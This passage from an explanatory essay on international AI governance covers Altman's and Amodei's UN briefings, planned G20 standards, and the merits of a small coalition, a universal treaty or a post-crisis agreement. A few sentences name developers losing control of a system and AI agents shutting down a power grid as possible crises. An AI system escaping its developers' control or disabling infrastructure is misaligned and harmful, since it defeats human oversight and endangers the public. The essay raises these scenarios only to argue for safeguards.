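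The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and very little time. A compact that both the United States and China could sign would probably have to leave out the inspections that the September call left open.

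### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

Companies don't sign treaties, but they can lobby against them, and they hold much of the evidence inspectors would need. OpenAI's leaders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In May 2026 the company backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member. According to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, the body would probably work on safety benchmarks, share information about risks, and coordinate policy on risky uses. A body with those tasks could work without most of the IAEA's inspection powers.

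The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Altman said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. He also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe.

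Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua reports in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) that he also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, notification of serious incidents, and systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments.

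Both companies therefore support some international rules, and Amodei's proposals come closer to a compliance body because they include verification. Xinhua's account of each company's proposals doesn't include an authority that could refuse or stop a training run. The companies may gain commercially from common standards because these would also bind their competitors. That is no reason to dismiss the proposals, but governments would need to write the tests with experts who don't work for the companies being tested.

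Two former officials have also argued for control of AI. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland and later the UN's human rights chief. Ahmet Üzümcü headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, and Syria joined during his tenure. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) write in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Robinson had already called for an international AI safety body in May 2023 with The Elders, a group of former leaders.

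### Three routes to agreement

Governments could begin with a small coalition, negotiate a treaty open to every UN member, or prepare for an agreement after a crisis.

| Route | Coverage | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coalition | Misses most frontier developers unless the United States or China joins | Limited, since outsiders had no say in the rules | Could start within a year or two |
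| Universal UN treaty | Potentially every country, though any can stay out | High, since all states can negotiate | Probably years, even for general duties |
| Agreement after a crisis | Could include both powers if the crisis threatens both | Uncertain, since a few governments may write the rules in haste | Possibly months, but only after the harm |

The main argument for a coalition is that the alternatives are too slow. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore (NUS), proposes an agency that committed states, scientists and companies could start without waiting for everyone else. The agency would build on the existing network of AI institutes, support common tests and help poorer governments develop expertise. Bayer (2025) argues in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* that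 the European Union should lead such an effort because of its experience with regulation.

A coalition without great powers can make strict rules because its members give up little. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all lack major powers. Even smaller states may withdraw when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states did when they left the landmine treaty because of Russia.

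An AI coalition would have leverage over suppliers that the landmine campaigners lacked. The signatories of the September call include the Netherlands, home of the chip-printing machine maker ASML, and Germany, home of Zeiss, which makes the machines' mirrors. In theory these governments could block sales of the machines to countries that rejected inspections. But ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by cutting those off. The coalition could more realistically restrict access to its own market, though that would not stop a company in Texas from training a model.

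A universal treaty would give poorer countries a say in rules that affect them. The UN has started to build a common base of evidence through a scientific panel. Maria Ressa described the panel's report to UN News in July 2026 as independent science from every region. Balakrishnan argued that an agreement would last only if it gave every state a meaningful stake, not just those with the best models or the most money.

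Negotiations open to all countries can move quickly. Governments negotiated the UN climate convention in about 15 months, and it took effect less than two years after it opened for signature. The talks went quickly partly because the convention set no binding limits. Chatham House researchers warn that requiring consensus at the UN could weaken an AI agreement to what the least willing governments would accept. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus, has produced no major treaty in more than 25 years.

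Negotiators can avoid a deadlock by voting, but the states a treaty most needs may still not join. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the General Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including 10 Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. Four months before that deadline, governments had reached no such agreement, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

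Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits could overcome this deadlock. They expect rapid progress only when doing nothing becomes too damaging, perhaps after AI failures freeze financial markets, an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target or developers lose control of a system. They want governments to have treaty texts, red lines and shutdown procedures ready for such a crisis. They also propose giving AI institutes a formal role in emergencies and setting up direct lines of communication between rival governments.

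The best evidence that a crisis can quickly bring governments to agree on an international body is the financial crisis of 2007–08. G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They could move so fast because they were strengthening a forum that had existed since 1999. Agreement took much longer after Covid-19. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, and the United States had already left the talks.

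The effect of a crisis would depend heavily on its kind. If terrorists used a stolen model to make a pathogen, the United States and China would have a common enemy. If AI agents shut down a country's power grid and its government blamed a rival, the United States and China might compete harder on AI. The main reason not to rely on a crisis to win consent is that some accidents could be too large to recover from.

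A crisis doesn't guarantee that governments will give an international body strong powers. After Chernobyl, they agreed within months to report accidents, but the wider Convention on Nuclear Safety followed only in 1994. Under it, countries review one another's reports but have no right to inspect reactors. Advocates of AI inspections would therefore need a complete treaty text and some trained inspectors before a crisis. A coalition could prepare both without American or Chinese consent, and could test the inspection procedures in its own data centres.
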